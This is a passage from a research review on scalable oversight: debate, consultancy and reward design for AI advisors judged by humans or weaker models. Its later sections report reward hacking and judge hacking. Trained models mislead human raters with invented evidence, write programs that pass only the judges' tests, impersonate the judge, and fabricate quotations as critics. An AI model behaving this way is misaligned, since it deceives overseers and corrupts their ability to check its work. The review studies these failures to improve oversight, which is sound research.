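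People leave even more information unused when they judge whether videos are fake. Guo and colleagues reanalysed decisions by 5,524 people and compared them with the best decisions possible with all the available information. People's unaided decisions contained about 15% of that information's value, the AI's predictions about 65%, and people's decisions after seeing those predictions only about 30%.

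### Helping people check facts

Raters who use too little of an AI's information on some questions may rely on it too much on others. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) explained that an assistant can raise raters' average accuracy while lowering their accuracy on the cases the assistant gets wrong.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI searched the web to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, and it was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided people. The researchers therefore wanted people to decide those cases, and tested nine ways for the AI to help them.

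The only form of help that clearly raised accuracy was showing raters the search results and quotations that the AI had selected as evidence, without its reasoning, verdict or confidence. When the AI's verdict was right, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but lowered it significantly below the unaided level where the AI was wrong. Using the AI's verdict on the easier sentences and a vote of raters who saw only the evidence on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy overall.

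After more practice, unaided raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% over the full set, and the evidence no longer helped raters on the hard sentences. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now made them worse. A reward fitted to novice judges might therefore teach an AI advisor habits that harm experienced judges.

A larger study on safety questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous, found much the same thing. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. They combined the judgments into committees of three, which were right 62.5% of the time without help, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet alone. They tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet gave up to three candidate answers with reasons. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts and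 filled in the answers it was confident about.

| Committee accuracy | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% to 61.7% | 62.5% to 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% to 20.6% | 36.2% to 21.8% |

The first figure in each pair is for unaided committees. The comparison isn't randomized, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop, but the drop is large under both methods.

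The information-gain reward would favour Gemini's assistance because it made the committees slightly more accurate overall, even though they caught far fewer of Gemini's mistakes. This weakness matters if the committee is there to check the AI. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided committee would be right 78.0% of the time. If the committee had seen Sonnet's suggestions, that would fall to about 72%.

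### Counting the same evidence twice

Informative advice can make a person worse at the task if they count shared evidence twice, a mistake known as *correlation neglect*. Amin and colleagues give an exact formula for how much this mistake hurts performance when the task is to estimate a number and the penalty is the squared error.

Suppose that a surveyor is estimating the cost of a repair. A source's *precision* is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so a higher precision means a better source. Let the precision of the surveyor's prior knowledge be τ₀, that of the inspection τₕ and that of an AI's estimate τₐ. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the surveyor has already seen. A surveyor who treats the AI's estimate as independent has an expected squared error of

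1/T + 2λτₐ/T², where T = τ₀ + τₕ + τₐ

The first term is the error the surveyor expects to make. The second is the extra error due to the overlap, which the surveyor doesn't know about.

If τ₀ = τₕ = 1, the surveyor working alone has an expected squared error of 1/2, or 0.50. The AI is weaker, with τₐ = 0.5, and the surveyor already has 80% of the AI's evidence. After hearing from the AI, the surveyor believes the expected error has fallen to 1/2.5 = 0.40, but it has actually risen to 0.40 + 0.128 = 0.528.

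The AI's estimate still has value, because a surveyor who allowed for the overlap could use the new fifth of the evidence to reduce the error by 0.007, to 0.493. Counting the rest twice adds 0.035 to the error. With this much overlap, a surveyor who ignores it benefits from the AI only if the AI's precision is above 1.2, and at that point the surveyor would do better to use the AI's estimate alone. A weak AI starts to increase such a surveyor's error when the overlap exceeds one half.

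Knowing about the overlap may not be enough either. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a perfectly rational person who can see how often an AI agrees with them but doesn't know how accurate it is. If the AI is somewhat informative and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's, a suitable small shift towards the AI is guaranteed to help. If their errors do tend to coincide, the guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough, and the person poor enough, to make up for it. In real forecasting and social science data, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models tended to coincide. Prompts such as asking a model to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it.

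### Information offered, information absorbed and confidence gained

If we assume bell-shaped beliefs and the log score, we can express the surveyor's case in bits and compare three quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | In the surveyor's case | Reward that tracks it |
|---|---|---|
| Information the AI offered | +0.01 bits | None of the five |
| Information the surveyor absorbed | −0.07 bits | Information gain |
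| Confidence the surveyor gained | +0.16 bits | Uncertainty reduction |

"Information offered" is what a perfect reasoner would gain on average from the AI's estimate. A developer could reward advisors for this, using Guo and colleagues' measure, but this reward would cover information that people ignore, as they did with most of the AI's information about fake videos. It would also reward the surveyor's AI for making the surveyor's estimate worse. An information-gain reward would discourage this advice, at least until the surveyor learned to discount the repeated evidence. An uncertainty-reduction reward would encourage the AI to repeat what the surveyor already knows.

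Rewards for agreement or for changing a judge's beliefs track none of the three, since a judge's opinion can change without any of them rising. Adding several rewards together doesn't solve the problem, because it only sets how much accuracy an advisor can give up for a given gain in confidence and still increase its total reward.

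## Experiments with weaker models as judges

Testing advisors on people is slow. Collecting the human judgments for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) took over a thousand hours of people's time. Many researchers therefore use a weaker language model in place of the human judge. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgments from models, about 150 times as many as from people, and Elasky and colleagues put the cost of 976 debates about computer programs at $58. Researchers can also have a model judge the same question with and without the advice, with no memory carried over between the two, and can show the same transcript to several judges to compare how much each one gains. The gap between the judge and its advisor is meant to resemble the gap between a person and a future AI, although a weak model's mistakes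 may differ from a person's.

### Hidden stories and easy comparisons

As in the New York experiment, Khan and colleagues gave their advisors a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see. Model judges picked the right one of two answers 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no advisor. A judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time.

The researchers also made the advisors more persuasive without using any correct answers. An advisor drafted up to 16 arguments and sent the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge, which is a mild form of training on an agreement reward. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones.

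In this experiment, the judges' only disadvantage was that they couldn't see the text. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used nine sets of questions. Six had no hidden article, so the advisors' main advantage in those was greater knowledge or skill. Debate still led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, but on the text questions with nothing hidden, it was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself.

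The two usual baselines, a judge with no advice and a judge with one consultant, are easy to beat. A judge who can't see the story will gain from almost any genuine quotation. When the consultant's answer is chosen at random, beating consultancy may show only that hearing both sides is better than sometimes hearing just the wrong one.

In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for instead of being assigned one at random. In Kenton and colleagues' study, it chose correctly on 88% of the questions about an article the judges couldn't see, and judges were about equally convinced whether its choice was right or wrong. Judges were more accurate on these questions with open consultancy than with a debate in which one side chose its answer. A developer who compared accuracy alone would prefer consultancy, even though the consultant could persuade judges about as well of a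 wrong answer.

### Does the truth pay?

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong test of an oversight method. Their main example is a judge that accepts whatever answer the advisor argues for. In an informal check with arithmetic problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would be right just as often while providing no oversight.

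They propose measuring the *agent score difference* instead. The researcher runs each question twice, with the advisor arguing for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. Let p be the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and let w be the probability that the judge gives the false answer in the second. The agent score difference is

log p − log w

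Suppose the judge ends up 80% sure of the truth after hearing the case for it, and 60% sure of the falsehood after hearing the case for that. An advisor with a logarithmic agreement reward would then get log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 in natural logarithms, more for defending the truth than for defending the falsehood. The two probabilities needn't add up to one, because they come from separate conversations.

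The agent score difference measures the advisor's incentive, not how much the judge learned. The table compares three imaginary judges. Its last three columns are in nats.

| Judge | Belief in the advisor's answer when it is true | When it is false | Agent score difference | Gain from an honest advisor | Average gain if a coin toss picks the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 50%, believes almost anything | 99% | 99% | 0 | 0.68 | −1.61 |
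| Starts at 50%, mildly sceptical | 80% | 60% | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Starts 90% sure of the truth, ignores advice | 90% | 10% | 2.20 | 0 | 0 |

Honest advice earns the most reward with the judge that learns nothing from any advisor, but earns no more than a lie with the judge that learns the most from an honest one.

These figures also assume an agreement reward. With an information-gain reward, the credulous judge's advisor would earn 0.68 for the truth and lose 3.91 for the falsehood, so the judge's credulity would strengthen the incentive to be honest. With an uncertainty-reduction reward, the advisor would earn the same amount for both.

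Incentive and accuracy coincide when two copies of one model debate and speak at the same time. The judge then reads the same transcript whichever debater we are scoring, so w equals 1 − p, and the agent score difference is the log odds that the judge gives to the truth. That difference still includes what the judge knew before the debate, so the unaided judge's log odds must be subtracted to measure what the debate added.

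### A test with arithmetic

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure, the agent score difference, on 100 grade-school arithmetic problems, and used Claude to write a plausible wrong answer to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was the judge. The five advisors were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The researchers used Brier scores, which avoid infinite values and keep the agent score difference between −2 and 2.

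| What the judge received | Agent score difference | Judge's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
| No advice | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 | −0.34 |
| A conversation with a consultant | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

The ranges cover different numbers of turns and speaking orders. A judge scores 0 if it is certain of the right answer and −0.5 if it always says 50%. The score assumes that advisors defend the truth more often when doing so brings a higher reward.

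Telling the truth had its largest advantage under debate, but the margin was small because GPT-4o mini could already solve most of the problems. With no advisor, its score difference corresponds to an average probability of about 81% on the right answer, compared with about 85% after a simultaneous debate. A single argument left the advantage of telling the truth almost unchanged but made the judge less accurate, so an advisor's incentive to tell the truth does not guarantee that the judge learns from it.

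Consultancy did worse than no advice on both measures, and the judge would have scored better by always saying 50%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The instructions may also have contributed, because the researchers told consultants that their only goal was to convince the judge and that correctness didn't matter, while they told the advisors who gave a single argument to expect an opponent.

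This was a small demonstration with one judge and easy problems. The researchers got the false arguments by telling models to argue for a wrong answer, and a model that had learned to deceive might do it better. Averages can also hide rare cases where a lie earns a very high reward, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases in future.

Their distinction also applies to newer methods. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two advisors who disagree look for the exact point in dispute, then keep their own answers or adopt the other's. On expert-level questions, weak judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. But the paper's analysis assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer the advisors agree on, so accuracy depends mainly on the advisors. If they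 agreed on a false answer, the judge would accept it as readily as a true one. Jiang and colleagues assume that advisors are generally reliable and acknowledge that dishonest ones would defeat both this method and ordinary debate.

They also prove that judges can be guaranteed to benefit from advice only if at least one advisor is more capable than the judge.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues found that greater capability isn't enough. In their experiments, a stronger model (the proposer) solved a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution. In debates, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. In consultancies, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

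The experiments measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41%.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy | Wrong solutions approved, as a share of all verdicts | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself |
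|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 16.0% to 8.7% | 99% to 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 18.3% to 8.3% | 88% to 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 27.7% to 18.5% | 100% to 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 13.5% to 13.5% | 82% to 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 13.3% to 14.9% | 67% to 53% |

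In the last two columns, the first figure is for consultancy and the second for debate. About 26% of the largest Qwen model's solutions were wrong. Its judge approved roughly 60% of these wrong solutions after a consultancy and a third after a debate. False approvals matter most in training because they reward bad work, while a false rejection only withholds reward from good work.

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had practically no advantage, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic to summarize. Because both conditions were missing in the same two pairings, we can't tell from these five whether either would be enough alone. The figures for checking also come from another model's reading of the transcripts.

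One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's program rejected s only if s was below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples supplied with the problem and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge could check it with a simple sum instead of assessing the whole program. It tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that even the flattest tree totals 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and rejected the program.

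Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. With the largest Qwen model, the judge's macro-F1 was 66% when it saw only the solution, 69% when it also read the proposer's defence, 85% with the solution and one critique, and 83% after a full debate. In the three pairings where debate helped, removing the later speeches changed at most 6% of verdicts. Adding a second consultant didn't raise macro-F1 to the level reached with debate, and with the smallest judge it lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

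An information-gain reward calculated after each speech would therefore give the first critique most of the credit and the rebuttals almost none. That seems fair for labelling solutions, but it could be a mistake in training. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's marginal-value mechanism, the possibility of a reply keeps the first speaker honest even though nobody replies. Elasky and colleagues did not test training, so we can't tell from their results whether the possibility of a rebuttal has this effect.

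### One critique, several values

Elasky and colleagues also gave the largest Qwen model's debates, unchanged, to a stronger judge. Adding the critique to the solution had raised the original judge's macro-F1 by 18.5 points, but it raised the stronger judge's by 4.6, because the stronger judge could spot more of the mistakes without it.

The original judge's instructions also affected the results. They told the judge to distrust the proposer and build its own counterexamples, which sometimes led it to invent bugs in correct programs. With simpler instructions, the unaided judge did much better and the value of the critique fell to 10.1 points, so nearly half of the apparent gain had come from poor instructions. The gain of full debate over consultancy also fell, from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

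A developer who rewards information gain must make sure that the judge does its best before hearing the advice, or the advisor will earn credit for things the judge could have worked out alone. The developer also can't use reward to compare advisors that face different judges, and an advisor's reward will fall as its judge improves.

An advisor can also lose reward because the judge rejects a correct argument. In one gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge replied that the code handled this case separately, which it didn't, and approved the program with 99% confidence. An information-gain reward would have penalized the critic for this verdict, while an uncertainty-reduction reward would probably have rewarded it.

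Other experiments have also found that a critique's usefulness depends on the model receiving it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compares ways of organizing models that solve mathematics problems and review each other's work. In one comparison, a reviewer with 88% precision was less useful than one with 72%, because the solver acted on only 9% of the more precise reviewer's useful critiques, compared with 74% of the other's. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) similarly found that the quality of a critique of writing, judged in isolation, didn't reliably predict how much it helped a particular model revise its work.

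Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, suggest testing a critic on a small set of problems with known answers before relying on it. The test would check whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. That is sensible, but it assumes that the results will carry over to problems without known answers.

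The known answers also need checking. In earlier experiments with the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate raised the judge's false-approval rate from 30%, when the judge saw only the solution, to 90%. They traced this largely to faulty problems and tests. An automated review flagged 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 problems. One problem called for a series covering every day between two dates, inclusive, but its test accepted only a series one day shorter. Both debaters wrote sensible programs and the judge approved them, but they failed the test. An information-gain reward based on that test would have penalized advisors for convincing the judge that correct programs were correct.

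### Judges that already know the facts

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates about science and technology to several model judges, which answered before and after reading.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
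| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy didn't help Claude Sonnet 4 either, and its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. The human judges gained from debate, but they had started with much lower accuracy. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and most of these models already knew the relevant facts. That can't explain why Gemma's accuracy fell so much. It may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments, like the Gemma model in Kenton and colleagues' study.

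To give the models more to correct, Carro and colleagues planted a true or false general belief in each judge's instructions. Debate tended to reinforce whatever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had received. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Consultancy weakened both kinds of belief, so accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with a false one. Debate may have reinforced beliefs because it always gives the judge an argument for the side it already favours. Some other models did correct themselves. For example, accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50% to 60% across both kinds of belief. The instructions told judges to stay in character but to change their minds for good reasons, so some of these results may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

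Using more judges didn't reliably help. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after reading a debate, their discussion lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven copies that didn't need to agree, outnumbered judges gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong answers only 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed models, outnumbered judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a developer who bases an advisor's reward on several judges should probably mix models and avoid requiring copies of one model to agree on a verdict.

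## What advisors learn when they are trained on these rewards

Most of the advisors described so far were not trained for their effect on a judge. Training can teach an advisor to do things it was never instructed to do, including tricks that nobody anticipated.

### Learning to look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two models of about 7 billion parameters to win human approval. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Having people rate every attempt would have been too expensive, so the researchers automated the rewards. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one that predicted whether people would accept an argument and one trained on users' preferences between chatbots. They rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests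 in the benchmark, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted acceptance of the argument | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
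| Chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models themselves became hardly any more accurate. With the first reward, the judges ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, quoted the passage selectively and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read and had fewer of the obvious bugs that people look for. In one case, the trained model's program passed all three tests that a judge wrote for it but only 33% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program. An advisor can therefore learn to produce misleading test results even when the judge chooses the tests. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they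 hadn't become careless.

None of these rewards depended on the judge's certainty, but judges still accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence on the reading questions. The bonuses were designed to discourage judges from answering 50%, so their ratings aren't reliable as probabilities.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on a correctness reward. The models became more accurate and misled people much less. People judging the programs became better calibrated, but those judging the reading questions often ended up unsure, because the reward had not improved the model's explanations. An advisor can thus learn to give correct answers without learning to inform its overseer, which an information-gain reward is meant to prevent.

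### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic could prevent this kind of judge hacking. They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept unchanged. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems. The model being trained solved slightly fewer at first, but with training it soon solved more.

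In the debate runs, one model played both solver and critic, and the two roles split the judge's votes. Other runs had no critic, and one of these based its reward on the correct answers.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the truth. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

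The difference between training with and without a critic matters more after accuracy peaks. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when its verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it, fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. A developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that maintains its peak accuracy is much safer to use.

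The solver without a critic had learned to insert commentary pretending to be the judge. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's own response shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, the solver didn't learn to do this, although it still took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

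The critic's default instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. At first it often did so, but late in training it rarely did. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Critics with openly adversarial instructions learned the same behaviour.

The reward also taught solvers that the researchers had told to give wrong answers to ignore that instruction, and they reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. Advisors may therefore also learn to ignore an instruction to be truthful, like the one that helped in the conspiracy-theory experiments, if the reward conflicts with it.

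### When the critic hacks the judge

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. The researchers think judge hacking like this is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players in a similar way.

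They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to under 50 words. The critic began to fabricate quotations and falsely accuse the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge became much less reliable. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments without training, speeches after the first critique had added almost nothing. A reply may make a difference only when the critic has learned to exploit the lack of one. The solver's replies had flaws too, including capital letters and accusations against the critic.

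Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one that had a worse outcome for the judge. The concurrent experiment used easier mathematics problems and an open-weight Qwen model as both solver and critic. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emphatic language. When it had two turns, it learned to agree with the solver in the first and call the solution wrong in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge, a small Llama model, increasingly rejected correct solutions.

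The solver still became more accurate. Training compared several attempts at the same problem, so the solver could keep learning even if a harsh critic lowered the reward for all of them, as long as correct attempts still scored slightly higher than wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues think the problems were too easy for the Qwen model, which led the other researchers to restrict its reasoning artificially. That may explain some of the difference. But the critics in both experiments had the same incentive to get every solution rejected, and both exploited the judge when they could.

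An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), had models argue an assigned side of questions about a text. After training, an 8-billion-parameter debater won 82.5% of its debates against its untrained version, and a consultant convinced the judge 52% of the time, up from 36%. Debate training made the judge more accurate, but explicit refutation didn't seem to affect the judge's decisions. Much of the benefit may have come from simply hearing both sides.

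Judge hacking also seems to generalize easily. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. This gap grew far less for the model trained on the judge's votes. They suggest this is because the judge makes the same exploitable errors on most problems, while mathematical skills are specific to particular kinds of problems. If so, training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could teach an advisor to exploit the judge's errors everywhere.

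### Paying the critic for a correct verdict

In another run, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic when the judge reached the correct verdict, so the critic had to support good solutions and oppose bad ones. This is close to an information-gain reward. They didn't subtract the judge's initial score, but doing so wouldn't have changed the critic's incentive.

This run used a fixed solver and the known answers. The critic learned to say whether a solution was correct more easily than it learned to convince the judge of the right verdict. It became reasonably good at the first task, but its reward for the second rose only slowly.

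Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or too reluctant to change its verdict, but they didn't investigate. Another possibility is that the truth-based reward removed the easiest way to score well. Suppose half the solutions are correct, and a critic can always get the judge to reject a solution by using emphatic language. This trick would be rewarded every time under an ordinary debate reward, but only half the time under the truth-based reward, which is no better than if the judge decided at random. To do better, the critic needs arguments that work when they are true and fail when they are false, which are presumably harder to find. Reading the critiques from this run might show which explanation is right, but the researchers did not analyse them in detail.

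The reward may also have encouraged the critic to make the judge overconfident. It would have done so if it was the share of votes for the correct verdict, as in the main runs, because that is a linear scoring rule.

### Writing for a reader who makes forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, used a proper scoring rule and a much more compliant judge. They took trivia questions with known answers and turned each into a request for a paragraph on the topic. A model wrote the paragraph, and a reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question. The writer's reward was

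log f(y)

where f(y) is the probability the reader gave to the correct answer, y. Suppose a paragraph says that the answer is A with 60% confidence or B with 30%. If B is correct and the reader follows the paragraph, the writer gets log 0.3, or −1.20. A paragraph that flatly asserted A might leave the reader with only 1% on B, for a reward of −4.61. The writer can therefore gain by admitting doubt.

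Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained their model, Llama 2 7B, to express doubt. They sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another model combine them into a summary that expressed more confidence in the claims that appeared more often. They then trained Llama to imitate these summaries.

Human readers would have been too slow for the training itself, so Band and colleagues used two small models. One found possible answers in the paragraph, and the other gave each answer a probability. These probabilities didn't automatically add up to 100%, and a writer could have exploited a reader that gave every answer a high probability, so the researchers penalized totals that differed from 100%. They also penalized the writer for moving too far from its starting behaviour, to make it less likely to exploit quirks of the artificial reader.

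The comparison model had the same base but was trained on whether its paragraph contained the correct answer. Readers of the forecast-trained model's paragraphs were far better calibrated and at least as accurate. This held for human readers as well as simulated ones, so the model is unlikely to have merely learned a code that only the simulated reader understood. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions and, without further training, to biographies. Readers of the small forecast-trained model were about as well calibrated as those of GPT-4, although GPT-4 was much more accurate.

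The experiment by Band and colleagues is the clearest evidence that an advisor can learn from its effect on a reader's score. But they told both human and simulated readers to ignore what they already knew, so the reward measures how much a paragraph would help someone with no opinion. It wouldn't discourage an advisor from repeating what a judge already knows, and the experiment doesn't show how to help a judge who argues back. In the biographies, some of the gain in accuracy came from vaguer claims.

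The compliant reader probably made learning easier than it was for the critic in the mathematics experiment. If a paragraph lists possible answers with percentages, the reader only has to copy them. A reader that only copies provides no oversight, so the only incentive to be honest comes from the answer key.

### Rewarding explanations and stated confidence

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) also bases one model's reward on another model's predictions. A teacher model receives a question with its solution and writes an explanation. The teacher's reward depends on how much probability a student model assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation.

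The teacher could earn a high score by repeating the solution, which would teach the student nothing about similar problems. The method therefore adds a second reward for explanations whose steps make sense to the student given the question and what it already understands. An information-gain reward has the same loophole. If the judge believes the answer without evidence, the advisor has no reason to provide any. That may be harmless while there is an answer key to check every statement against, but without the key, the judge has no evidence to check.

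*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does without a reader. The model gives an answer and its own confidence, q, that the answer is right. It receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty from a proper scoring rule. Suppose the answer is right with probability p and the penalty is the squared error. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only if the model states its true confidence. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer it thinks is most likely. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a proof that the method encourages both accuracy and calibration for a particular class of proper scoring rules.

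The restriction matters because a log penalty can make a knowingly wrong answer score better than the model's best one. With natural logarithms, a model that is 60% sure of its best answer expects a reward of 0.60 − 0.67, or −0.07, if it gives that answer and states its confidence honestly. It could get zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and honestly stating 0% confidence, but that answer would be useless. This problem arises whenever the model's confidence in its best answer is below about 65%.

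*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that the choice between rules that favour the same honest report in theory can still affect what a model learns from a limited number of examples. A developer therefore can't choose a rule on strict propriety alone.

### Rewards for an agent's own beliefs

Researchers have made more use of belief-based rewards for agents that look for information themselves. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small Qwen models to play Twenty Questions. After each answer, the researchers measured the probability that the model privately gave to the secret word. Besides a reward for winning and penalties for inefficient play, each question earned

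λ × max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0)

where bₜ is the probability after question t and λ sets the weight of this reward. If an answer raises the probability of the secret word from 1% to 4%, the question earns log 4, or 1.39, times λ. If the probability falls, the question earns nothing but loses nothing either.

The 4-billion-parameter model won 33.7% of games after this training, compared with 24.4% after training on the outcome alone and 13.3% before either kind of training. It also learned more quickly to avoid repeating questions. The reward worked best with a small weight, 0.05 or 0.1, and too large a weight harmed training. Auzina and colleagues needed the secret word to calculate the reward, so the method doesn't work for questions without a known answer.

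In the retrieval method of *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, a model answers a question several times with and without the documents it has found. Another model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and each group's share of the probability represents the first model's belief in that answer. The entropy of these shares, called *semantic entropy*, doesn't depend on which answer is right, so a reward for lowering it could favour a model that becomes confidently wrong. The paper acknowledges this and instead rewards the rise in the log probability of the correct group.

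Adding this reward to one for correct final answers raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven sets of questions from 29.9% to 34.6% at the best weight, 0.6. Accuracy was 32.7% at a weight of 0.2, 31.5% at 0.4, 30.4% at 0.8 and 32.0% at 1.0. This uneven pattern suggests that some of the advantage at 0.6 may be luck, although every positive weight did better than zero.

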